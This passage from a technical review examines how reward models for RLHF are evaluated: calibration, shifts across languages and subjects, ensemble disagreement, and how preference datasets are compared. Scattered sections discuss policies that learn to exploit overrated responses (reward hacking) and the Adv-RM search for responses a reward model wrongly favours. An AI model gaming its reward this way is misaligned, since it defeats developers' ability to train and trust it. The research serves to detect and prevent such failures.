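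Without the last factor, this would be the policy the true reward produces. With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating a response by one point multiplies its probability relative to a correctly rated response by about 22,000.

Before the policy is trained, the blind-spot reward model correctly ranks 99.7% of pairs of different responses drawn from it. After the policy is trained with $\beta = 1$, the dangerous answer E makes up 51% of its output, and the reward model ranks only 20% of such pairs correctly, even though its scores have not changed.

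Collecting more preference pairs from the starting policy may not keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited data can be insufficient if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. Training then fits the model as well as possible to the starting policy's responses, but a later policy's responses would need a different fit. In a toy task with a very small reward model, accuracy on the current policy's choices fell quickly as the policy changed, and the true reward rose and then declined.

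Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r)}$$

Reweighting the existing preference pairs needs no new labels. In a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the resulting policy's summaries above reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. But the weights may have contributed little. To keep them stable, Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, so a pair that had become a billion times more likely would count at most 2% more. The method also measures drift from a recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method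 reached 71.7%.

### A first baseline from 2023

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) separates shifts in prompts from shifts in responses. The researchers started with a small DeBERTa reward model and a dataset of human preferences between summaries, which resembled the model's training data. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, one language at a time.

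| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

If the reward model was overconfident at every level of confidence, the last column gives its average confidence. On that assumption, translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. Translating the prompts lowered accuracy by two points and confidence by nearly six. Because the model had been overconfident to begin with, this drop in confidence improved its calibration, so the improvement is not evidence that it handled translated prompts better.

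To control the size of the shift more precisely, the team randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. Translating the responses had a similar effect to changing about 15% of the words in the English responses.

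Good calibration on heavily scrambled text is less impressive than it sounds because, as LeVine and colleagues warn, the original preference labels may no longer hold there. If scrambling has made two summaries unintelligible, neither is better, and a reward model that gives both the same score will look well calibrated, as the constant model did. Random scrambling is also a much easier test than a search like the gibberish attack.

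Scrambling the prompts lowered accuracy and confidence less than the team expected, even when the prompts were completely random. This fits the earlier finding by Shen and colleagues that reward models can largely ignore the prompt when judging answers.

The experiment covers one small reward model, one task and three European languages. Machine translation may also have blurred differences between the summaries, so some of the lost accuracy may come from labels that no longer fit the translations.

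### Other languages

Larger tests confirm that accuracy falls in other languages, but by widely varying amounts. On M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3% lower than in English for generative reward models, and more than 8% lower for conventional ones and for models trained with direct preference optimisation. Among the ten best models, the average drop was 6.2 points for chat and 2.3 for reasoning. One conventional model lost 20.8 points on chat. Training on more languages helps. *mR3* (2025) reports that its multilingual judges narrowed the gap between English and other languages.

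These studies measured only accuracy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also measured confidence, in 25 "decision models", which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. They do not learn from preference pairs, but developers use their probabilities much as they use reward model scores, for example to block a harmful request. Across 13 languages, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8. A confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy among accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil, which doubled the error rate.

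LeVine and colleagues saw the same overconfidence on inputs close to the training data, in models that were far smaller and three years older. The accuracy loss depended heavily on the underlying language model. In Tamil, it averaged 15.4 points for models built on Qwen3.8 and 4.0 points for those built on Gemma 4. Rescaling the probabilities with 500 labelled items per language reduced the ECE from 4.1% to 2.9% but could not restore the lost accuracy.

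Du and colleagues also found that models were more accurate on items translated by a language model than on human translations of the same items, in all 23 comparisons. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with human translations and 6.2 points lower with machine translations. Testers who use a language model to translate an English benchmark may therefore underestimate how much accuracy drops in other languages.

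Scores can shift between languages even when accuracy stays high. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) compared four reward models and four language-model judges on M-RewardBench and found that both kinds tended to give higher scores in languages with less training data. One Skywork reward model correctly ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones. But with the same score cut-off for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

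Zhou and colleagues warn that a policy might learn to switch languages to get more reward, but their experiment doesn't test this. They translated each prompt along with its responses, so the shift may come from the arbitrary constant for each prompt, which a policy can't exploit. Testing their warning would require scoring responses in several languages to the same prompt. Zhou and colleagues also describe the benchmark's translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate and had people check the results, so translation quality could account for some of the differences.

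### Specialist subjects and different preferences

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, such as predicting sentences and drafting indictments. The best general language model used as a judge, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 78.3% for the best fine-tuned reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2, scored only 70.9%.

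The paper concludes that general preference data hardly transfers to law, but its results suggest another explanation, because the best judges are much larger than the fine-tuned models. Among models of the same size, reward training seems to have helped. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% as an ordinary judge, and a Skywork reward model built on it scored 78.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 67.4% and 70.9%. Knowledge of Chinese and of law probably matters more than the type of reward model. The test also changes both subject and language for models trained mainly on English preferences. Huang and colleagues did not measure calibration.

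Fewer tests examine whose preferences count. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences, using responses that are equally correct but differ in style. The best of 24 models was right on 70% of pairs and picked the best of four responses 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer serving users with different tastes needs a reward model that can identify which taste applies, but one trained on pooled labels has learned a mixture of them.

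### Calibration on a policy's own responses

A fixed benchmark cannot show whether a reward model stays calibrated while a policy trains on it. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. A 27-billion-parameter decision model supplied the reward, which was its probability that the final answer was correct. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check every response without showing the decision model the answer key.

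They corrected the probabilities by Platt scaling on 1,024 answers from four other language models, then froze the correction. Each training run produced 25,600 responses. To separate the effect of the reward from that of training in general, they kept everything else the same and changed only the reward:

| Reward used in training | ECE on the policy's responses | Accuracy on 500 new problems |
|---|---|---|
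| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 14.1% | 75.5% |
| Decision model | 7.4% | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The ordinary judge used the same underlying language model, prompt and calibration data as the decision model, but took its probability from the language model's next-token predictions. Both judges' average rewards stayed below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run, by 4 to 6 points for the decision model and 9 to 13 points for the ordinary judge. Neither gap grew as the policy changed, and the researchers found no sign of reward hacking with the decision model.

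Halving the calibration error did not clearly produce a better policy. The 1.3-point difference between the two judges has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1. One reason is that the training algorithm learns only from differences between answers to the same problem. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all correct or all wrong, so there was almost nothing for a better judge to distinguish.

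The result was worse on problems that the policy usually failed. In a separate run on 1,758 of these, the decision model's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and the ECE rose to 11%. A change in the share of correct answers may explain much of this. In the calibration data, 36% of the mathematics answers were right. Suppose that an answer rated at 50% there really had a 50% chance. If right and wrong answers still look the same to the judge, Bayes' rule gives

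$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{odds of a correct answer now}}{\text{odds of a correct answer in the calibration data}}$$

That answer would have a 27% chance of being right on hard problems, where only 17% of answers are correct, and an 82% chance on ordinary ones, where 72% are correct (the rate on the new problems before training). A judge that still gives it a 50% chance will be overconfident on the hard problems and underconfident on the ordinary ones. The errors went in these directions but were smaller than the rule alone would imply.

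The policy trained on hard problems gained 1.9 points on the 500 new problems, compared with 3.1 for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this narrow margin to overconfidence, but the reward in this run also gave partial credit for steps before the first error, which raised the reward for wrong answers by design.

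The same correction, fitted only on mathematics, worked less well for other subjects:

| Answers tested | ECE, decision model | ECE, ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (the calibration data) | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Academic knowledge | 7.4% | 11.5% |
| Following instructions | 7.5% | 30.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| Code | 14.2% | 23.3% |

On code, answers that the decision model rated above 90% before correction were right 74% of the time. Refitting the correction with 100 labelled code answers lowered the ECE from 14.2% to 9.0%.

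This is the most direct evidence available on calibration during training, but it comes from one run per reward, one small policy and a judge about 15 times its size. A hundred training steps may also be too few for the policy to find the judge's weaknesses. The study tested a conventional reward model only on fixed data, where it predicted preferences better than the decision model on two benchmarks built from pairs. Whether a Bradley–Terry model's implied preferences stay calibrated as a policy trains on it is still an open question.

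### Low scores as a warning sign

If developers could detect unfamiliar inputs, they would know when to distrust a reward model. LeVine and colleagues tried the energy score, a method borrowed from classifiers. For two responses with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, it is

$$S = -\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)$$

A classifier tends to give higher outputs to inputs that resemble its training data, so low outputs, which produce a high energy score, suggest an unfamiliar input. This method needs only the reward model's scores, so it can be used even when the training data is private.

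The energy score had modest success at detecting distribution shift. Given one familiar and one shifted example, it identified the shifted one 73% of the time when only the responses were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. Guessing would give 50%. A cut-off that correctly classified 95% of one group misclassified 60 to 72% of the other.

A deeper problem with using the energy score as a defence against reward hacking is that a response with an undeservedly high reward has a low energy score, so it looks familiar. Any policy that learns to raise the reward will therefore also learn to pass this test. The energy score also depends on the arbitrary constant for each prompt, since adding 10 to both rewards lowers $S$ by exactly 10 without changing the implied preference. And if reward models score less familiar languages higher, as Zhou, Resck and colleagues found,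 the energy score will make those languages look more familiar.

### Disagreement between reward models

Another warning sign is disagreement among reward models trained on different samples of the data or in different random orders. Their scores should be similar where the training data is enough to determine the score and vary more where it isn't.

Bukharin and colleagues checked whether disagreement also indicates poor quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in the random order of their data, and measured how the disagreement between them correlated with a known gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so disagreement was almost useless for judging their quality. It was −0.70 on responses from their Adv-RM attack, where higher disagreement tended to go with lower quality.

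The difference makes sense because either model may score an ordinary response too highly, so disagreement has no particular direction. The first model scores all attack responses highly, so a large disagreement means that the second model gives the response a low score. The attacker was also trained to find responses that the second model scores low, so the strong correlation is partly a product of the method.

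This matters because some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward during training. Suppose two reward models score answer A at 1.2 and 0.8, and answer B at 0.9 and 0.9. A has the higher average, but subtracting the standard deviation lowers its reward to 0.72, and B wins. If disagreement is unrelated to quality, the penalty adds noise to comparisons between ordinary answers, as Bukharin and colleagues warn. A more promising rule would apply the penalty only above a level that ordinary responses rarely reach:

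$$r_{\text{penalised}} = \bar r - \kappa \max(0,\; s - \tau)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score, $s$ the disagreement, $\tau$ the cut-off and $\kappa$ the strength of the penalty. Adv-RM uses a similar cut-off to select attack responses, but that does not show that it would work as a penalty in training.

Penalties of this kind don't help when the reward models share a mistake, such as a preference for long answers. Bukharin and colleagues note that combining reward models in earlier work slowed reward hacking but didn't prevent it.

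Disagreement between reward models also helps decide which response pairs to label. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) scored responses to 1,000 rewritten prompts with ten reward models. For every two models, they selected the ten response pairs on which the models' preferences differed most, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the resulting 450 pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B 24.9%.

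The 24.9% means that the model was wrong in about three-quarters of its sharpest disagreements with other models. It does not estimate ordinary accuracy, because when two models prefer opposite responses, one must be right and the other wrong. The average therefore has to be close to 50%, and across the ten models it is 49.9%. A high score on these disagreements also does not show that a model is robust. The top-scoring model here is the same reward model that Adv-RM attacked with 100% success, according to human judges.

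### Reporting results by distribution

An average over several distributions can hide a reward model's failure on the one that matters. *DualEval* (2026) checks two reward models against human preferences and reports the results separately for each subject. Its public reward model agreed with people on 71% of mathematics pairs but only 57% of coding pairs. A single figure for all 891 pairs would have been 62%.

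The same approach could cover every property. The table shows what such a report might look like for an invented reward model:

| Distribution | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Rankings changed by harmless edits | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | 76% | +1 point | 6% | 10% |
| New prompts, on medicine | 72% | +3 points | 8% | 15% |
| New responses, in another language | 68% | +9 points | 15% | 30% |
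| New labellers, same pairs | 70% | +7 points | 6% | 12% |
| The policy's responses after training | 59% | +17 points | 12% | 55% |
| Average | 69% | +7 points | 9% | 24% |

Testers need about 1,000 labelled pairs per row to fill in the accuracy column, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points. Some pairs need labels from several people, so that testers can tell whether low accuracy comes from a weak reward model or from disagreement among the labellers. The third column shows the direction of the calibration error, which ECE does not, but the full report should also include ECE and the Brier score. Testers should fit any rescaling on the held-out pairs and freeze it before they measure the other rows. They can then refit it with 100 labels from each distribution and report both results, to show how much of the error those labels remove.

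Harmless edits have the same effect in the first and fourth rows because both rows use the same texts. Attacks have to use the same search budget in every row.

The policy's row needs the most care. Testers should sample responses at several points in training, and label a random sample separately from the highest-scoring responses. The random sample measures the reward model's overall performance, while the highest-scoring responses are where overrated answers will appear first. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, similarly recommends watching for responses with unusually high rewards but little independent support. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that regularly tests proposals its learned evaluator rates highly, then adds the real outcomes to the records the evaluator uses for later predictions.

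Developers can reuse the results in the first four rows for as long as they keep the same reward model. They have to measure the last row again for every new policy and whenever they weaken the penalty for drift, because either change can lead training to a different set of overrated responses.

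## Judging preference datasets through the reward models they produce

Developers choosing between two preference datasets usually can't tell from reading them which will produce the better reward model. The indirect route that Lambert and Calandra suggested, testing the reward models instead, rests on an argument with three steps:

1. If two reward models start from the same language model and go through the same training, any difference between them comes from their data.
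2. A difference in consistency, adversarial robustness or calibration therefore reveals something about the datasets.
3. What it reveals matters for the policies that developers later train.

If all of this holds, we can rank preference datasets by testing the reward models trained on them. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) found no existing work that measured and compared preference datasets, so even an imperfect method would be useful.

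### What counts as the same training

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared three sets of public preference pairs. The largest is a mixture of about 700,000 pairs that other researchers had assembled. The team gathered another 378,000 pairs from seven datasets, then selected 80,000 of these, favouring mathematics, code and responses from stronger language models. They trained two language models on each set and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

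| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B, all categories | Llama-3.1-8B, hard chat | Gemma-2-27B, all categories | Gemma-2-27B, hard chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 86.9% | 67.3% | 88.1% | 71.7% |
| 378,000 | 91.8% | 84.5% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| 80,000 | 92.5% | 87.3% | 93.8% | 91.4% |

The smallest dataset produces the best reward model with both language models. Its advantage over the largest dataset comes mainly from hard chat. On ordinary chat, the dataset of 700,000 pairs does best.

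The data may not have been the only difference. The team trained on the 700,000 pairs using the approach of the researchers who assembled them. The paper also says that two passes through the 378,000 pairs gave as many updates as the other two sets received, which can't be true of both. In batches of 128, two passes through 378,000 pairs take about 5,900 updates, while two passes through 80,000 take about 1,250. The extra updates may have caused some overfitting, which could account for the roughly one-point difference between these two sets.

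No training schedule treats datasets of different sizes equally, because equal passes give the larger dataset more updates, while equal updates repeat each pair in the smaller dataset more often. A learning rate that suits clean labels may also cause overfitting on noisy ones. Researchers can address these problems by giving every dataset the same tuning budget, such as eight combinations of learning rate and number of passes, and comparing the best result for each. They can also compare equal-sized samples to separate the effect of the pairs' quality from the effect of their number.

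Chance also affects the scores, because the score head starts with random values and the training pairs are shuffled. The Skywork comparison gives only one score per combination, so it doesn't show how much scores vary between runs. For a score near 92%, the limited number of test items alone produces a standard error of about half a point. Noise of that size can't explain a five-point gap that appears with both language models, but it could explain the 0.7-point gap between the two smaller sets on Llama. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the smaller gap is due to chance.

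To study the effect of dataset size, Shen, Sharma and Qin trained reward models on increasingly large samples of four datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena votes, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. With HH-RLHF, 10 to 25% of the pairs were enough to reach 95% of the final accuracy, depending on the language model. SafeRLHF required at least half, so its pairs are less redundant.

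Training on more preference pairs often did not improve RewardBench scores and sometimes lowered them. UltraFeedback was best for chat at every sample size, HH-RLHF was best for reasoning, and SafeRLHF was best for safety. On safety, 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs produced better results than 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. An overall ranking of these datasets therefore depends on how much weight a developer gives each category.

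### Separating the data's biases from inherited ones

A reward model can inherit a bias from the language model it starts from, and testers might mistakenly attribute that bias to the preference data. Two reward models built on the same language model inherit the same bias, so it can't explain a difference between them unless it interacts with the data. Researchers can also measure the bias before and after training on a dataset to see how much it changes.

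Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this with two public reward models built on DeBERTa. One had learned from three datasets about summaries, web answers and instructions. The other had learned from the same three plus HH-RLHF. GPT-4-turbo marked every response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were "target" features that the dataset should teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 were "spoiler" features such as eloquence. The team then fitted

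$$r(x, y) = \alpha_x + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, f_k(y) + \text{error}$$

where $f_k(y)$ is 1 if the response has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_k$ is the number of points the feature adds when the others stay the same. The term $\alpha_x$ absorbs the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, so the estimates come only from differences within a pair.

Training on HH-RLHF raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the coefficient for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the change in the harmlessness coefficient raises the implied probability of preferring a harmless answer over an otherwise similar harmful one from 30% to 89%. The two models' scores have similar ranges, so a change of scale doesn't explain these shifts.

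This is good evidence that adding HH-RLHF made the reward model reward harmlessness. It doesn't show that HH-RLHF does this better than another safety dataset would, because no third model was trained on one. The coefficients also depend on GPT-4-turbo's judgments of what is harmless.

The second reward model still ranked 26% of HH-RLHF's pairs against the human label after training on them. The first model had ranked some of these correctly, amounting to about 8% of all pairs. Revel and colleagues suspect that the labels are at fault. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but on only 34% of those that both got wrong. Many of the pairs that both got wrong may be mislabelled or ambiguous, though GPT-4-turbo and the reward models might also be making the same mistakes.

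In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to trace specific biases to training data. They tested four reward models, all trained on a cleaned version of the 80,000 Skywork pairs, for bias toward five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair of versions.

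The reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on 39.4% of these pairs. The paper calls this disagreement rate "miscalibration", although it involves no probabilities. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the reward models tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored. This matters more than the paper's point that the features were nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's.

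The training pairs explain only part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response used a list, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. But people also liked lists in the rewritten pairs, and the reward models agreed with people more on lists than on any other feature. When only one response used jargon, it was labelled the better one only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs.

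The labels are an even less likely explanation for the bias towards vague answers. The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, although human preferences about vagueness were much the same in the training data as in the test. When used as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also favoured vague answers far more than people did, and none of them is a Skywork reward model. The bias may therefore come from something that language models have in common. The study can't settle this because all four reward models learned from the same pairs. Researchers would need to train the same language models on different pairs to find out.

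The team's attempt to fix the reward models is stronger evidence that data matters. They took pairs in which neither response showed a feature, rewrote the rejected response to exaggerate it, and fine-tuned the models on the new pairs, mixed with some Chatbot Arena pairs. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection for length in newer reward models.

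This experiment shows that new data can remove a bias, whatever its origin. It also shows that general benchmarks can fail to detect an improvement in training data. Average RewardBench scores stayed about the same, so a developer using them to compare the old and new training sets would have had no reason to prefer either.

### Why wrong labels can go unnoticed

Shen, Sharma and Qin swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random 30% of training pairs, then measured how much of the original held-out accuracy remained:

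| Starting language model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena votes | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise very well. Some of these figures are weaker evidence of that than they seem, because a model that guessed at random would also keep a large share of the original accuracy. If the Llama 2 reward model scored 70% on HH-RLHF before the swaps, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%, only five points above chance.

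The Bradley–Terry model explains why random swaps do so little damage elsewhere. If a share $q$ of people prefer a response and a share $f$ of labels get swapped, the response wins with probability

$$q' = f + (1 - 2f)\,q$$

When a random 30% of labels are flipped ($f = 0.3$), a 95% preference becomes 68% and a 60% preference becomes 54%. Every majority remains a majority, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the responses in the same order. But the gaps between their rewards shrink, from 2.9 points to 0.75 in the first case, and accuracy can't detect this because it depends only on the ranking.

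Calibration can detect label noise, but calibration error may fall when the labels get worse. Swapping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback reduced the reward model's expected calibration error on RewardBench from 18.3% to 8.6%. The original reward model was evidently overconfident, and the noise made it less confident. A developer who ranked datasets by calibration error would have preferred the one with swapped labels. Rescaling both reward models' scores on the same labelled pairs before comparing them removes most of this effect. The Brier score then shows whether either model is better at telling clear cases from close ones.

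Real labelling errors are rarely random. Suppose that everyone agrees which response is better, and that it is the longer one in 60% of pairs. If hurried labellers also choose the longer response in three-quarters of the other pairs, 30% of the labels are wrong, as in the experiment. But a reward model that can't distinguish the mislabelled pairs from the rest will learn to score longer responses higher, and its accuracy will fall to 60%. Tolerance of random swaps is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will tolerate a dataset's real errors.

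The table also shows that a dataset's ranking can depend on the starting model. HH-RLHF tolerates noise worst with the first three language models but second best with Llama 2 Chat. Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat on part of HH-RLHF, so the model had probably learned much of what the correct labels would have taught it. A researcher who used only Llama 2 Chat would have judged the dataset differently. The best protection is to test with at least two language models, from different developers if possible.

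Some differences between datasets do not show up in accuracy. HH-RLHF contains many pairs of very similar responses, which should make them less informative. When Shen, Sharma and Qin trained only on pairs with dissimilar responses, the smallest reward model often improved, but models with a billion parameters or more did about as well when trained on a random sample of the same size.

### Overlap with the benchmark

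A dataset can also score well because it resembles the test. RewardBench's maintainers warned Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the Skywork data might overlap with the benchmark. A search for long shared phrases found 5,402 overlapping prompts among the 80,000 pairs, matching 673 RewardBench prompts. The team removed most of them and retrained the reward models. Average accuracy rose by 0.6 points on Llama and 0.5 on Gemma, so the overlap had apparently not inflated the scores. The set of 700,000 pairs had 15,349 overlapping prompts and still ranked last.

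Shared prompts are less of a problem than shared judgments about the answers. The team suggests that many of the removed pairs may have favoured different qualities from the ones that RewardBench rewards.

Training data can still have the same style of question as a benchmark after the prompts they share are removed. The Skywork data includes 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that pairs good answers with well-written ones containing specific errors. RewardBench's hard chat category tests much the same thing. Training on such pairs may teach a reward model to penalize errors in well-written answers generally, or only in tests of this type.

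Later filtering raised the Gemma model's score from 93.8% to 96.8%, and the team wrote that it was unclear whether this reflected overfitting or a real improvement. A new test set, written after both datasets and in a different style, would help distinguish the two, as would running the same search for overrated responses on a reward model trained on each dataset. Adv-RM's success against the Skywork Gemma model doesn't by itself show that the Skywork data made the model more vulnerable.

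### Whether the ranking carries over to policies

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores barely predict which of several good reward models will train the best policy, so two datasets whose reward models differ by a few points may be equally useful. Reward-model tests can at least rule out a bad dataset. Using one language model throughout also avoids the mismatch between reward model and policy that hurt some policies in that study.

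Developers can instead judge a dataset by training policies on it directly. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimisation to train eight language models on each of five public datasets, with the same training settings, and averaged the results over 14 benchmarks. TuluDPO, the largest dataset, came first with all eight models. The order of the next two depended on the model, with ORPO, a general-purpose mixture, scoring higher than UltraFeedback for three models and lower for the other five. Large differences between datasets seem to hold across language models, but small ones often don't.

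This experiment needed 40 training runs and no reward model, so the indirect method has to provide more than a ranking. A test of the reward model could show that a dataset teaches a preference for flattery, which the 14 benchmarks wouldn't reveal because they mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The experiment doesn't show whether reward-model tests predict policy results. To find out, researchers would have to train both reward models and policies on the same datasets and compare the two rankings.

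### Scoring data with an existing reward model

Some researchers reverse the method and use an existing reward model to judge the data. Djuhera and colleagues scored every pair in the five datasets with FsfairX, a public reward model. Its scores matched only 70 to 80% of the labels in four of the datasets and a higher share in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs. They treat the mismatches as possible labelling errors.

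They could equally be errors by FsfairX. Let $d$ be the share of labels that are right and $m$ the share of pairs that the reward model gets right. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree with probability

$$a = d\,m + (1-d)(1-m)$$

If a reward model agrees with 75% of a dataset's labels, the labels could be perfect and the model right 75% of the time, or both could be right about 85% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone.

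The mistakes are probably not independent either, which makes the method circular. FsfairX comes from the researchers who assembled the 700,000-pair mixture, which includes UltraFeedback and an earlier version of HelpSteer, another of the five datasets. If FsfairX learned UltraFeedback's mistakes, it will score those mistakes as correct. TuluDPO overlaps substantially with UltraFeedback, so it would benefit too.

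Filtering by such scores can strengthen a bias. Suppose that labellers chose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, and that a reward model biased towards length agrees with 55 of those labels but only 20 of the other 40. Keeping only the pairs on which it agrees leaves 75, and the longer response is the chosen one in 73% of them, up from 60%. A reward model trained on the filtered data will be even more biased towards length.

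Djuhera and colleagues have a partial answer, because they tested their filter by training policies on the data it helped select. Their new mixture, UltraMix, contains pairs that FsfairX ranked the same way as the label and that met other criteria for quality and subject. It is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but all eight language models had a higher benchmark average when trained on it. Most of the benchmarks have answer keys, so FsfairX's preferences could not have produced the gain. The reward scores may still have contributed little, since UltraMix also draws on more sources. An early version that did not balance subjects did worse than TuluDPO on code and, with Llama, on mathematics and instruction following.

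Code-Preference-Pairs shows the risk of judging a dataset only by the agreement between its labels and a reward model. Its labels had the highest rate of agreement with FsfairX, and training on the dataset raised Llama's score on a coding test from 57.9% to 70.7%. But it also lowered the score on science questions from 55.0% to 45.1% and left the overall average almost unchanged.

One mistaken score can make a bad pair look like the best in the dataset. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two common measures of a pair's value, which often conflict. The first is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, where larger is better. The second is how much more the current policy has raised the likelihood of the preferred response than of the rejected one since training began, where smaller is better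 because the policy still has something to learn from the pair.

In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy favored the right answer by 5.5 points. A measure of how far the policy still had to move put this pair at 11.7 points, nearly seven times the average. The team's own measure takes the difference between the sizes of the two gaps, which is 0.7 here, below the average of about 1.3. Because the team's measure depends on the current policy, a pair's value can change during training and isn't a fixed property of the dataset.

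### Reading and relabelling the pairs

Testers can inspect a preference dataset directly, without a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues counted how often labels favoured lists, and the language model and training settings could not have affected that count. However, testers can only count features they have already thought of.

Newer methods look for patterns in preference data without starting from a list of them. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) learns plain-language descriptions of the data. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) sorts the 700,000-pair mixture by training a reward model on it. The model has 20 "experts", and each prompt goes mainly to a few of them. The paper describes in words what each expert handles, such as requests for advice on a personal, professional or academic challenge, and uses the earlier paper's measure of how well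 a description fits.

Inspecting a dataset can show that its labels favour a feature, but not that a reward model will learn to favour it. The imbalance for lists was large but fairly harmless, while the smaller one for jargon accompanied a serious bias. Inspection and testing therefore work best together, since label counts suggest which biases to test for and testing shows whether the reward model learned them.

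Relabelling by people finds a different kind of fault. Suppose that new labellers agree with 75% of a dataset's labels. If 30% of the labels were swapped at random, the formula for random swaps predicts that agreement would fall to 60%. With 400 relabelled pairs from each version, that difference is more than four times its standard error, so relabelling would clearly detect the fault, even though the fault might barely change a reward model's accuracy.

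Relabelling can mislead if the new labellers have different tastes from the original ones. Testers should give the new labellers the original instructions and collect several labels per pair. Pairs where a reward model and a language-model judge both disagree with the human label, as in *SEAL*, are a good place to look for errors. But testers also need a random sample to estimate how common errors are across the dataset.

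### A protocol for comparing two datasets

Suppose people labelled the 60,000 pairs in dataset A and a language model labelled the 90,000 in dataset B. A developer wants to know whether B produces worse reward models because of its data.

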